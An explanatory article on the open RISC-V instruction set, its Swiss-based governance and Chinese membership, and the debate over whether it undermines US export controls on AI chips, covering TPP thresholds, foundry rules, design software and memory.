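# RISC-V International and whether an open instruction set weakens AI chip export controls

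## What RISC-V is, who maintains it, and what US chip controls restrict

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an open instruction set, a free specification of the instructions a processor carries out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2010. RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit with members from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere, now maintains it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. Some members of Congress fear that an open instruction set helps Chinese firms get around those restrictions. Many analysts doubt this, because firms must still design and manufacture a chip that uses the specification.

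### From an instruction to a chip

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in a few dozen small slots called registers. A typical RISC-V instruction, `add x5, x6, x7`, adds the numbers in registers 6 and 7 and puts the sum in register 5. It is stored in memory as the 32 bits 0000000 00111 00110 000 00101 0110011. The second, third and fifth groups are the register numbers 7, 6 and 5 in binary, and the remaining groups together mean "add". The full list of such instructions, with their bit patterns and exact effects, is an instruction set architecture (ISA). The smallest 32-bit version of RISC-V has 40 instructions. Optional extensions add more, including 187 for vector arithmetic, which applies one operation to a whole row of numbers. Software compiled for an ISA runs on any processor that follows it, which is the main reason firms share ISAs instead of inventing their own.

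The ISA specifies what `add` must do but not how. An implementation is a processor design that follows the ISA. Its designers decide how many additions the processor can do at once, how it predicts which instruction comes next, and how much fast memory is placed beside it. Most of the engineering and trade secrets are in the implementation. Engineers then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the design into a physical layout, a map of transistors and wires fitted to one factory's process. A foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC that manufactures chips for others, then makes the chip.

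RISC-V International publishes only the ISA and related specifications. In its FAQ, it compares the specification to a dictionary, which "can't run programs", and warns that anyone building a processor needs further intellectual property that may cost money. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), the burden of verifying a new design led companies between 2015 and 2019 to license finished RISC-V cores (complete processors, of which a chip may hold many) from specialist vendors. SiFive, founded by RISC-V's Berkeley inventors, set out to make custom chips, found this far harder than expected, and turned to selling core designs.

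*Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the very different terms on which firms get the three leading ISAs. Intel and AMD hold x86, the ISA of most laptops and desktops, and other companies buy finished x86 processors from them. Arm, a British company, licenses the ISA used in almost all mobile phones to firms such as Apple, which designs its own processors. RISC-V has no licence fee and no licensor who could refuse a customer. A company can build and sell a RISC-V processor, and keep the design secret, without joining RISC-V International. It needs membership only to use the RISC-V trademark.

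This difference matters most for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in phones, computers and servers. It matters less for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD typically use in-house ISAs for accelerators, so a free ISA removes no licence fee there. Nvidia's chips contain RISC-V cores, but these are small controllers for jobs such as power management and security. CSIS writes that Nvidia's "custom CUDA cores", its units for parallel arithmetic, rely on RISC-V, but it seems to confuse them with the controllers. Shipment figures are also not directly comparable, because CSIS's total of over 2 billion counts chips, while the one billion that Nvidia shipped in 2024 and the 650 million that Qualcomm has shipped are cores.

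The distinction between CPUs and accelerators may be becoming less clear. Krste Asanović, one of RISC-V's inventors and now its chief architect, wrote in the annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he had seen was using RISC-V. He has an interest in saying so, and some of those projects might use RISC-V only in a small controller, not in the arithmetic units. However, several vendors already sell RISC-V products with their own instructions for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the core operation of neural networks, and RISC-V International is developing three standard extensions for matrix operations.

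### From Berkeley to Switzerland

Asanović and two graduate students, Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman, began RISC-V in May 2010 at Berkeley's Parallel Computing Laboratory. David Patterson directed the lab, to which Intel and Microsoft gave $10 million over five years. RISC-V was the university's fifth "reduced instruction set computer", hence the name. The group published the first manual in May 2011. It filed no patents because, according to RISC-V International, the instruction set contained no new technology and drew on ideas at least 40 years old. In 2014 Asanović and Patterson published a paper arguing that instruction sets should be free, and 40 companies came to the first workshop in January 2015. The RISC-V Foundation started later that year with 36 founding members.

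According to RISC-V International, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA did not fund the original definition of the instruction set, but it funded some of the early processors that used it and played a significant role in later development. Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, a 2019 report, described the technology as "developed with Pentagon support", which could suggest a larger government role.

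The foundation was a Delaware corporation, and by 2019 its location worried some members. It then had over 325 paying members, including Qualcomm, the Dutch chipmaker NXP, Alibaba and Huawei, according to eeNews Europe's *RISC-V Foundation will move to Switzerland*. The foundation had first mentioned a move in December 2018. Late in 2019 its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that the foundation had met no restrictions so far, but that members around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were not an American corporation. The RISC-V International Association was founded in Switzerland in March 2020.

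The organisation maintains that no one country, company, government or event prompted the move, and that it "does not circumvent any existing restrictions". CSIS says outright in its explainer *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* that the organisation left to avoid potential breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. The two accounts are similar. According to CSET, export controls on Huawei had forced American firms out of important telecom standards bodies in 2019, so an American standards body with Huawei among its members had a precedent to worry about. Critics in Congress are suspicious of the move, and it does narrow what US regulators can reach.

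### Members, board and committees

CSIS put RISC-V International's membership at 4,600 in 2025, up from 236 in 2019. Moore (2026), in slides for the organization, reports that a third of members come from each of Asia, the Americas and Europe. Neither figure is a good measure of influence, because individuals, universities and non-profits can join for free.

Companies that pay RISC-V International higher membership fees get more say in how it is run. Under its *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026), each "premier" member that pays at least $250,000 a year appoints one director to the board. Premier members that pay $100,000 elect three directors jointly with "strategic" members, which pay between $5,000 and $35,000 depending on their size. Each premier member, at either fee level, may also appoint one person to the Technical Steering Committee. Members that pay no fee elect two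 directors.

The steering committee approves new work and ratifies the specifications that smaller task groups draft. RISC-V International's *Technical Committees & Working Groups* limits each company to one committee representative. Only members may take part in the working groups, but the archives are public, and RISC-V International holds the copyright in everything members contribute to a specification. Non-members can therefore read everything in the finished standard that a Chinese member can. Membership lets the Chinese firm influence what the standard contains and gives it earlier and closer contact with the engineers who write it.

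CSIS counted 24 premier members in 2025, with 12 in China, nine in the United States and one each in Taiwan, Brazil and Spain. The organisation's own pages from November 2026 broadly match this count. RISC-V International lists 22 directors on its board. Nine come from American organisations (counting Tenstorrent, which began in Canada), six from Chinese ones, five from European ones, and one each from Taiwan and Brazil. The six Chinese organisations are Huawei, Phytium, ESWIN, Stream Computing, the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip and the RIOS Laboratory in Shenzhen. The American organisations include Qualcomm, whose Lu Dai chairs the board, as well as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

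Chinese organisations have a stronger presence on the technical side. RISC-V International's *Technical Steering Committee* page also lists 22 people, nine of them from Chinese organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and six from American ones. The board and committee lists together show 21 premier members, 10 Chinese and 7 American, though the true numbers may be slightly higher because a member can leave a seat empty. Holding a seat also doesn't guarantee that a member takes part. The agenda for RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026) shows three members heading for probation in a review of participation: the American design-software company Synopsys, the Chinese chip firm Sanechips, and ICT, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

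Chinese organisations are the largest national group among the premier members and on the steering committee, but they don't have a majority on either governing body. Some of their contributions concern AI directly. Fujie Fan of Stream Computing led the design of the first RISC-V matrix instruction set, according to his biography as a steering committee member. Cooperation has continued so far despite worsening US-China relations. Shen (2026), in *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research*, quoted an Alibaba vice-president as saying that joint work on RISC-V "is already the reality". In September 2025, RISC-V International also gained the right to submit its specifications to the main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and it plans to submit the ISA.

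### What the US controls measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the current controls in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to CSET, that first round covered AI chips, the equipment to make them, and the servicing of that equipment by "US persons", a legal term for American citizens, residents and companies. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also from BIS, simplified and widened the definition of a controlled chip. In December 2024, BIS added more chipmaking equipment to the controls, along with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators need.

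The definition of a controlled chip stands in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, and it rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

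If a chip performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers, a datasheet would list 300 trillion operations per second, and the chip's TPP is 300 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. The calculation must use the "dense" rate, not the higher rate that some datasheets advertise, which relies on skipping zeros.

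The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Lower thresholds apply to chips with high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. The lower thresholds stop sellers from avoiding the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
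| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres escape the entry if their TPP is under 4,800.

These figures date from the February 2025 text. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), builds on them and took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends the controls to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, requires a licence for advanced chips sent to five more countries, and tightens the checks that foundries must make. Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the per-chip thresholds. The new limit for data centres, also measured in TPP, is 12 million in total, which equals 2,500 chips at 4,800 TPP each.

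An exporter needs a licence for a chip that crosses the threshold, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may grant one. In January 2026, BIS (2026) set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips to China, including independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply.

The formula does not include the instruction set, so adopting RISC-V does not lower a chip's score. The entry names graphics processors, neural processors, custom chips and several other types, and treats them all alike. An accelerator with a TPP of 5,000 needs a licence whether its instructions come from RISC-V, Arm or Nvidia's own engineers. Related entries cover software and technical know-how for controlled chips, but CSET found that the rules do not restrict chip architectures "except in narrow circumstances".

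The threshold governs chip shipments, but a Chinese company that designs its own accelerator from a public specification doesn't import one. US controls reach that company mainly through the foundry it hires or the equipment a Chinese factory needs to make the chip.

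## The case that an open instruction set weakens chip controls

RISC-V became an issue in Washington in October 2023, when four senior lawmakers called for action against it in statements to Reuters. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of "abusing RISC-V to get around U.S. dominance" in chip-design intellectual property, according to the Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Senator Marco Rubio predicted that China would one day lead the world in chip design unless the United States broadened its controls.

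Critics make three arguments. First, the United States can block a licence for Arm or x86 technology, but it has no such leverage over RISC-V, which needs no licence. Second, American engineers use their know-how to improve a standard that blacklisted Chinese firms also use. Third, ordinary CPUs may eventually become fast enough to fall under the controls.

### Two letters from Congress

On 1 November 2023, fifteen members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote to Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. They accused China of taking part in RISC-V "with the explicit purpose of undermining U.S. export controls". They wrote that governments have typically required licences for some uses and users of chip architectures, but that RISC-V lets China develop advanced chips without Washington's permission.

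The members' example was Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. Biren was "reportedly working with RISC-V technology", but the members did not say what for. Biren might use it only in small controllers, as Nvidia does. The example shows that a blacklisted AI company is interested in RISC-V, but not that RISC-V made its chips more powerful.

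The members asked the Commerce Department to require "U.S. persons" to get an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V or any other instruction set. They argued that this requirement would let the government see these dealings and stop transfers of expertise. They also wanted the United States and its allies to keep developing open-source chips together without China benefiting.

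Senator Mark Warner (2025) wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 30 September. He was more careful than the House members, acknowledging that RISC-V "holds great promise" for American and allied chip designers and that BIS has historically treated most open-source technology as outside its rules. His main concern was governance, because Huawei and the processor maker Phytium, both on the Entity List, had seats on RISC-V International's board.

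Warner urged BIS to consider using its "deemed export" authority, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. He would apply it where American firms contribute to projects that blacklisted Chinese firms help govern, and he also asked for guidance to companies on joining such organisations. His examples included RISC-V, the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used software for building neural networks, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which sets a standard for connecting supercomputers.

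### A licence that can be withheld

The leverage argument has little force for AI accelerators, whose makers typically use in-house instruction sets. For CPUs there is a real precedent.

In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its most powerful server processor designs, Neoverse V1 and V2. Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve export licences because the designs performed too well. According to a Reuters summary carried by Rappler, this was the first known case of Arm deciding it could not export its most advanced designs to China. The restriction came from controls linked to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Tom's Hardware article *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* also attributed the restriction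 to the American rules of October 2022.

The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and neither company answered Reuters' questions, but Arm confirmed the restriction in August 2023 when it filed to sell shares in New York. eeNews Europe's *ARM flags Neoverse risk of China technology restrictions* quotes the filing, in which Arm wrote that its fastest Neoverse processor "meets or exceeds performance thresholds" in both countries and needs a licence for delivery to China. Arm did not expect to receive one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Company Arm Discloses China-Related Export Licensing Challenges* (2023).

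The episode shows that export rules can keep Chinese customers from getting a good CPU design, even without a formal refusal. But the leverage was narrow, since Arm licensed slower cores to Chinese customers instead and told investors that the lost sales had not materially affected its business. Arm withheld a finished core design, not its instruction set, so the RISC-V specification alone could not have replaced it.

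The argument is stronger for a total cut-off from Arm, which would be a much greater threat. Arm temporarily stopped licensing to Huawei in 2019. According to the Reuters investigation in the Inquirer's *China bets on open-source chips as US export controls mount* (2024), Arm is the dominant architecture in China, and RISC-V is Beijing's long-term insurance against losing it. Banning Arm licences for every Chinese company would do enormous damage today. It would do less each year as more Chinese chips and software move to RISC-V, so the United States is losing a sanction it has never fully used.

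The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The US China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024) that China supports RISC-V precisely because it fears the kind of cut-off the select committee has in mind. If so, each use of the leverage gives Chinese firms another reason to escape it. This is a good reason to doubt that the leverage will last, but it also implies that RISC-V is the way to escape it.

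### American work on a shared standard

The House members wrote that much of RISC-V International's work "is said to involve U.S. semiconductor engineering talent". CSIS quotes Serge Leef, a manager at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, as saying it was "not unlikely" that RISC-V would let China "save 20 years of engineering and catch up to Western technology overnight".

Software written for RISC-V might save several years of work, though the specification is unlikely to save anyone 20. A program compiled for Arm or x86 does not run on a RISC-V processor, so a new instruction set needs its own versions of operating systems, compilers and databases. American companies do a lot of this work. Google, Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Red Hat belong to the RISE project, started in May 2023 to speed up RISC-V software. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a member too.

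More of this software is now reaching servers. At a RISC-V summit in Shenzhen in October 2026, an executive of SiFive, the American core designer, said that Red Hat had adapted its commercial version of Linux to SiFive's hardware. He added that Nvidia's CUDA and AMD's ROCm, the software that lets programs use the two companies' GPUs, now work on servers run by a RISC-V CPU. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported his remarks in *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026).

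Common standards can let one company's chips benefit from software written for another's. In June 2026 RISC-V International released the first full version of its server platform specification, which standardizes, among other things, how a server starts up, connects to other devices and reports faults. A single unmodified copy of Linux should run on any maker's compliant machine, according to *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). The Chinese company SpacemiT says its new V100 is the first chip to comply fully with the specification. Software that Americans write for SiFive's servers might therefore run on the V100 with little extra work.

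Leef's "overnight" is still far too strong. Krste Asanović told the Shenzhen summit that porting software is the fairly easy step and that tuning it for speed comes next. He expected RISC-V to take a long time to displace other architectures in data centres. The head of YashanDB, a Chinese database company, said its product now works on RISC-V but that a large performance gap remains.

Warner's letter is partly wrong about who governs the standard. He wrote that Chinese firms "represent nearly half" of the board, but CSIS that same year described a board split among the United States, China and Europe, with the Americans slightly ahead. Warner may have confused the board with the premier members, half of which were Chinese, and that would be an easy mistake to make. When Tencent joined and brought the Chinese share of premier members to 13 of 25, South China Morning Post's *Tencent joins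 open-source chip design community RISC-V* listed board seats among the benefits of premier membership, though not every premier member gets one. The Chinese share of the board is now just over a quarter.

Warner's more important claim holds up, since Huawei and Phytium both still have directors on RISC-V International's board. He could also have named Yungang Bao, who sits on the board for the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip and is deputy director of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is under US sanctions.

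Qi Xiaoning, the Alibaba vice-president quoted by Shen, said that American and Chinese companies cooperate on RISC-V for cloud computing as well as for small devices. But CSIS points out that firms can work on the standard without sharing confidential designs. The argument that cooperation transfers know-how is therefore more convincing for public software and informal contact than for trade secrets.

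### Faster CPUs and a fixed threshold

CSET, which opposes restrictions on RISC-V, concluded in 2024 that it "doesn't present a threat, yet", but described how it could weaken chip controls in the future. CSET wrote that BIS does not intend to ever loosen its performance threshold, while chips keep getting faster, so even the CPUs in phones and computers will probably exceed the threshold eventually and need a licence for export to China. Chinese firms would then want to design such CPUs themselves, and a widely used open instruction set would help them.

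The LX500, a new Chinese server CPU shown at the Shenzhen summit, has 48 RISC-V cores and an AI unit on the same chip that performs 75 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That unit gives the chip a total processing performance of 75 × 8 = 600. The main threshold of 4,800 is eight times higher. If the AI units in CPUs doubled in speed every two years, a successor to the LX500 would reach it in three doublings, or about six years.

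The Arm episode makes export limits on CPUs in general look less remote. By 2022, Arm's Neoverse V1 and V2 CPU designs were already too fast to export freely, though under a different limit. If such limits spread to CPUs in general, China will need substitute CPUs for many products besides high-end servers.

Even if the threshold never moves, BIS can still license chips that cross it. It might license a future CPU for China on conditions, as it can now do with Nvidia's H200, and Chinese buyers would then have less need for a domestic one.

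### What China has done with RISC-V

Chinese use of RISC-V has grown quickly. The Chinese market for chips in which RISC-V is the main processor rose from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan in *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (Zhang, 2026). The House members cited a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. China Daily reported that China accounted for half of the more than 10 billion shipped by 2022, a running total rather than one year's sales.

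Adoption on this scale matters to the leverage argument because a ban on Arm licences would not affect products built on RISC-V. But it does not show that anyone evaded a control. Most chips are far too weak to need an export licence, and Chinese companies like RISC-V because it is free and easy to customise, as Google and Qualcomm do. ITIF found no specific incident behind the security concerns in Washington.

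The Chinese state also has political reasons to promote RISC-V. In March 2025, Pan and Goh reported in *China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide* that eight government bodies were drafting the first national guidance on using RISC-V chips and might release it that month. The guidance does not seem to have appeared. In November 2025, Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry, was still promising more "top-level planning and policy support", according to SESEC's *RISC-V Conference Highlights China's Push for Global Open-Source Chip Leadership*. He called RISC-V a key route to self-reliance in AI chips and high-performance processors. In April 2026, he named its faster deployment as a priority for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities*.

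Xiong's statements support the leverage argument, since self-reliance means other governments can no longer cut China off. Early public spending was small by the standards of the chip industry. The Reuters investigation found that Beijing and dozens of state entities and research institutes put at least $50 million into RISC-V projects between 2018 and 2023. Bao estimated in June 2023 that Chinese RISC-V start-ups had raised at least $1.18 billion.

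XiangShan, the Institute of Computing Technology's processor project, matters more than the spending because it provides an open-source core design, which the specification alone does not. A Chinese company that cannot buy a top Arm core can start from XiangShan without paying for it, and SpacemiT's V100 already contains six XiangShan cores. In March 2026 its developers reported 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, a standard test of processor speed, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026). By October they had a version rated at 22 and had begun one meant to reach 26. These scores measure how much a core does per clock cycle, but a chip's actual speed also depends on its clock rate. XiangShan supports both the leverage argument and the one about future CPUs. It is weaker evidence for the argument about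 American know-how, because the academy has more than 600 hardware researchers of its own working on RISC-V.

Alibaba, which could not buy Neoverse V, now designs RISC-V processors and licenses them to others. Its 2026 range runs from the XuanTie C950, a CPU for cloud computing, to the E908A, a core for safety systems in cars. A version of the C950 for self-driving cars should follow by the end of 2027. Customers have shipped more than 6 billion chips with XuanTie cores, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics* (2026). Alibaba told the Shenzhen summit that 128 of its cores working together keep about 78% of their ideal combined speed, equivalent to roughly 100 cores. Alibaba is the clearest case for the leverage argument, though it might well have developed the same products if Arm had sold it everything it wanted.

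Reuters also found that Chinese military institutions were interested in RISC-V. The Academy of Military Sciences, part of the People's Liberation Army, published a patent in September 2023 that uses RISC-V to reduce malfunctions in chips for cloud computing and smart cars. The army's National University of Defense Technology was among the 15 largest filers of RISC-V patents in China. Researchers at Beihang University, whose scientists help develop military aircraft and missiles, presented a RISC-V chip for processing radar signals in 2022. None of these is an AI accelerator, and a radar chip can be useful at a small fraction of the performance that BIS controls. They still support the leverage argument, because the United States could try to stop Arm from licensing a processor design to a Chinese military institute, but the institute needs nobody's permission to use RISC-V.

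## The case that factories and design tools are the real limits

People who doubt that RISC-V weakens chip controls argue that a company can write its own instruction set or get one for free, but to make an AI chip it also needs design software, an advanced factory and fast memory, some of which the United States can block. Alibaba, for example, designs RISC-V processors, so it could have based its Zhenwu V900 accelerator on RISC-V if that had offered a clear advantage.

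Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, unveiled the V900 in September 2026 and plans to start mass production in early 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the most powerful AI chip in China and three times as fast as its predecessor (*Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip*, 2026). Alibaba has not given even a theoretical computing speed (Downing, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the chip's total processing performance (TPP) or compare it properly with Nvidia's chips.

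### The instruction sets of AI accelerators

Alibaba's T-Head built the V900 on its own "proprietary parallel computing architecture", according to *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had a RISC-V alternative, which CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) describes as a core that supports Alibaba's own matrix arithmetic instructions and can work with a separate Alibaba tensor engine. The V900 may still contain RISC-V controllers, and its proprietary architecture could borrow from RISC-V. But Alibaba, one of the strongest RISC-V designers in China, did not present its main AI chip as a RISC-V product.

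Huawei's Ascend accelerators use the company's own Da Vinci architecture, announced in 2018. Each core has one unit for multiplying small matrices, one for vectors and one for single numbers, and Huawei wrote the instructions for all three.

Nvidia's RISC-V cores are mostly controllers. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), based on a talk by Nvidia's Frans Sijstermans, reports that a typical Nvidia chip has 10 to 40 of them. One takes commands from the computer's CPU and translates them into settings for the GPU. RISC-V International's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (2024) states that the CUDA cores have their own instruction set and that RISC-V cores control them, so CSIS did confuse the two kinds of core.

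The one partial exception is a deep learning accelerator, separate from the GPU, in some Nvidia chips. Its RISC-V vector processor computes most of the neural-network layers that don't involve matrix multiplication. Dedicated hardware does the matrix multiplications, which are the heaviest part of the arithmetic.

Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba all fit CSET's observation that AI chips typically use in-house instruction sets. If they lost access to RISC-V, Nvidia would have to do a lot of work on its controllers, but neither Nvidia nor Huawei would have to redesign its main arithmetic units, and Alibaba probably would not either.

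### Design software

T-Head's engineers designed the V900 in China, and US controls cannot take away their skill. But a RISC-V processor needs the same electronic design automation (EDA) software as any other to turn its design into a layout for the factory. Three companies dominate the EDA market: the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned and based in Oregon.

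The United States has shown that it can cut off this supply. In August 2022 it restricted software for designing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, the type used in the newest manufacturing processes. In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the Commerce Department told the three companies that they needed licences to sell design software to China more generally. It withdrew the order in early July, after China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports.

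The wider restriction lasted only about five weeks, too short to show how Chinese designers would cope without the software. Many could have kept working with copies they already had. A longer ban would hurt more, because designers need updates for each new manufacturing process. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on the software keys that unlock such tools. But the US government traded the restriction away for rare earths, so it may not be willing to keep one in place for years.

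Ma Jihua, a Chinese technology analyst quoted in Zhang's article for the state newspaper Global Times, also named design software as a major bottleneck, along with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The article otherwise celebrates Chinese progress, which makes the admission more credible.

### The factory

Only a few companies can make chips at advanced nodes, the recent manufacturing processes that fit the most transistors on a chip. The largest, TSMC, uses American machines and software, so US "foreign direct product" rules can bring chips it makes in Taiwan under American export controls.

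Enforcing those controls is difficult because a foundry often can't tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. The customer may lie, or its contract may forbid the foundry to study the design. Another company may combine several less powerful silicon dies into one powerful product. BIS used to treat a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also cross the performance threshold.

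In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled chip for data centres. This covers chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres (nm) and below. A company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

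- The designer was on a list of 33 approved companies, such as Apple and Nvidia, or was an "authorized" company from Taiwan or certain other countries that agreed to extra reporting.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirmed the same transistor count.

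The transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

Companies headquartered in China can't join the approved list, because BIS thinks they might face pressure to give foundries false information. They could still use the two routes based on transistor counts until the rule of 19 November 2026 closed both to them, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. The rule also closed these routes to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Chinese companies might set up front companies. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the details could still change.

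The rule applies regardless of instruction set, but its effect on RISC-V is large. If a Chinese company designs a modest RISC-V CPU for a 5 nm process, a foreign foundry must now treat it as a data-centre AI chip and get a licence to ship it to China. To make the V900, Alibaba needs either a foreign foundry with such a licence or a Chinese factory.

SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has not allowed their maker, ASML, to sell them to China. SMIC makes 7 nm chips with older machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nm instead of 13.5 nm. It has to expose the finest layers several times to draw the same pattern, which takes longer and creates more defects. The United States can slow SMIC further by blocking machines, parts and repairs, but it can't take back the equipment SMIC already has.

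### Sophgo and the XuanTie C950

A RISC-V designer can lose access to its foundry, as the Beijing company Sophgo did in October 2024. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after a TSMC-made chip was found in a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, according to Taiwan News. The chip matched one that Sophgo had ordered, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. Sophgo denies doing business with Huawei.

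In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse any licence. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cites a risk of diversion to Huawei and other reasons, including Sophgo's sales to Chinese public security agencies, but does not mention the matching chip. The link between the chip and the listing is very likely, though it comes from press reports.

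The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Sophgo's companies one by one. A later rule would automatically extend such restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can still try to buy through an affiliate that BIS has not named.

Sophgo's most ambitious RISC-V product was the SG2380, a desktop processor. It had 16 RISC-V cores designed by SiFive and an AI unit that could perform 20 trillion operations per second, according to *Milk-V Goes After LLMs on the Desktop*. If that figure refers to 8-bit numbers, the unit's TPP is 160, one-thirtieth of the main threshold. Milk-V shelved the computer board it was developing for the chip and refunded its customers.

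Milk-V blamed "various uncontrollable factors" in a statement in the forum thread *Introducing the Milk-V Oasis with SG2380*. Some customers there blamed the loss of TSMC. Milk-V did not confirm this, and said the chip used a mature process outside the US restrictions. The evidence that losing TSMC was the cause is therefore only suggestive. The case does show that a free instruction set did not make Sophgo independent, since the company still relied on a foreign foundry and an American core design.

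Press reports in March 2026 called Alibaba's XuanTie C950 a 5 nm server chip, but CNX Software describes it as a core design that customers can build into their own chips. The 5 nm figure may refer to a test chip. The C950 scores about 22 points per gigahertz on the integer part of SPEC CPU2006, or about 70 at its top speed of 3.2 GHz. TrendForce reports a similar total score.

Alibaba did not say which factory made the C950, according to The Standard, so claims that TSMC made it are unconfirmed. If TSMC did, the C950 is a Chinese design that still depends on a foreign factory. TSMC could have made a small C950 chip under the old transistor-count routes, but it would now need a licence to deliver one to Alibaba. If a Chinese foundry made the C950, that would be evidence that the controls on factories are weakening.

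### Memory, packaging and software

AI accelerators need fast memory because their arithmetic units otherwise sit idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides that speed by stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it, so the December 2024 controls on HBM gave Washington another strong way to restrict China's AI chips. Chinese companies are trying to replace these suppliers, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own HBM in new Ascend chips. The V900 has 216 GB of memory, more than the 141 GB in Nvidia's H200, but capacity doesn't measure speed.

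The US has less leverage over packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one product, because China has large packaging companies of its own, such as JCET. The foundry rule's main effect here is to stop foreign companies from packaging controlled chips for Chinese designers.

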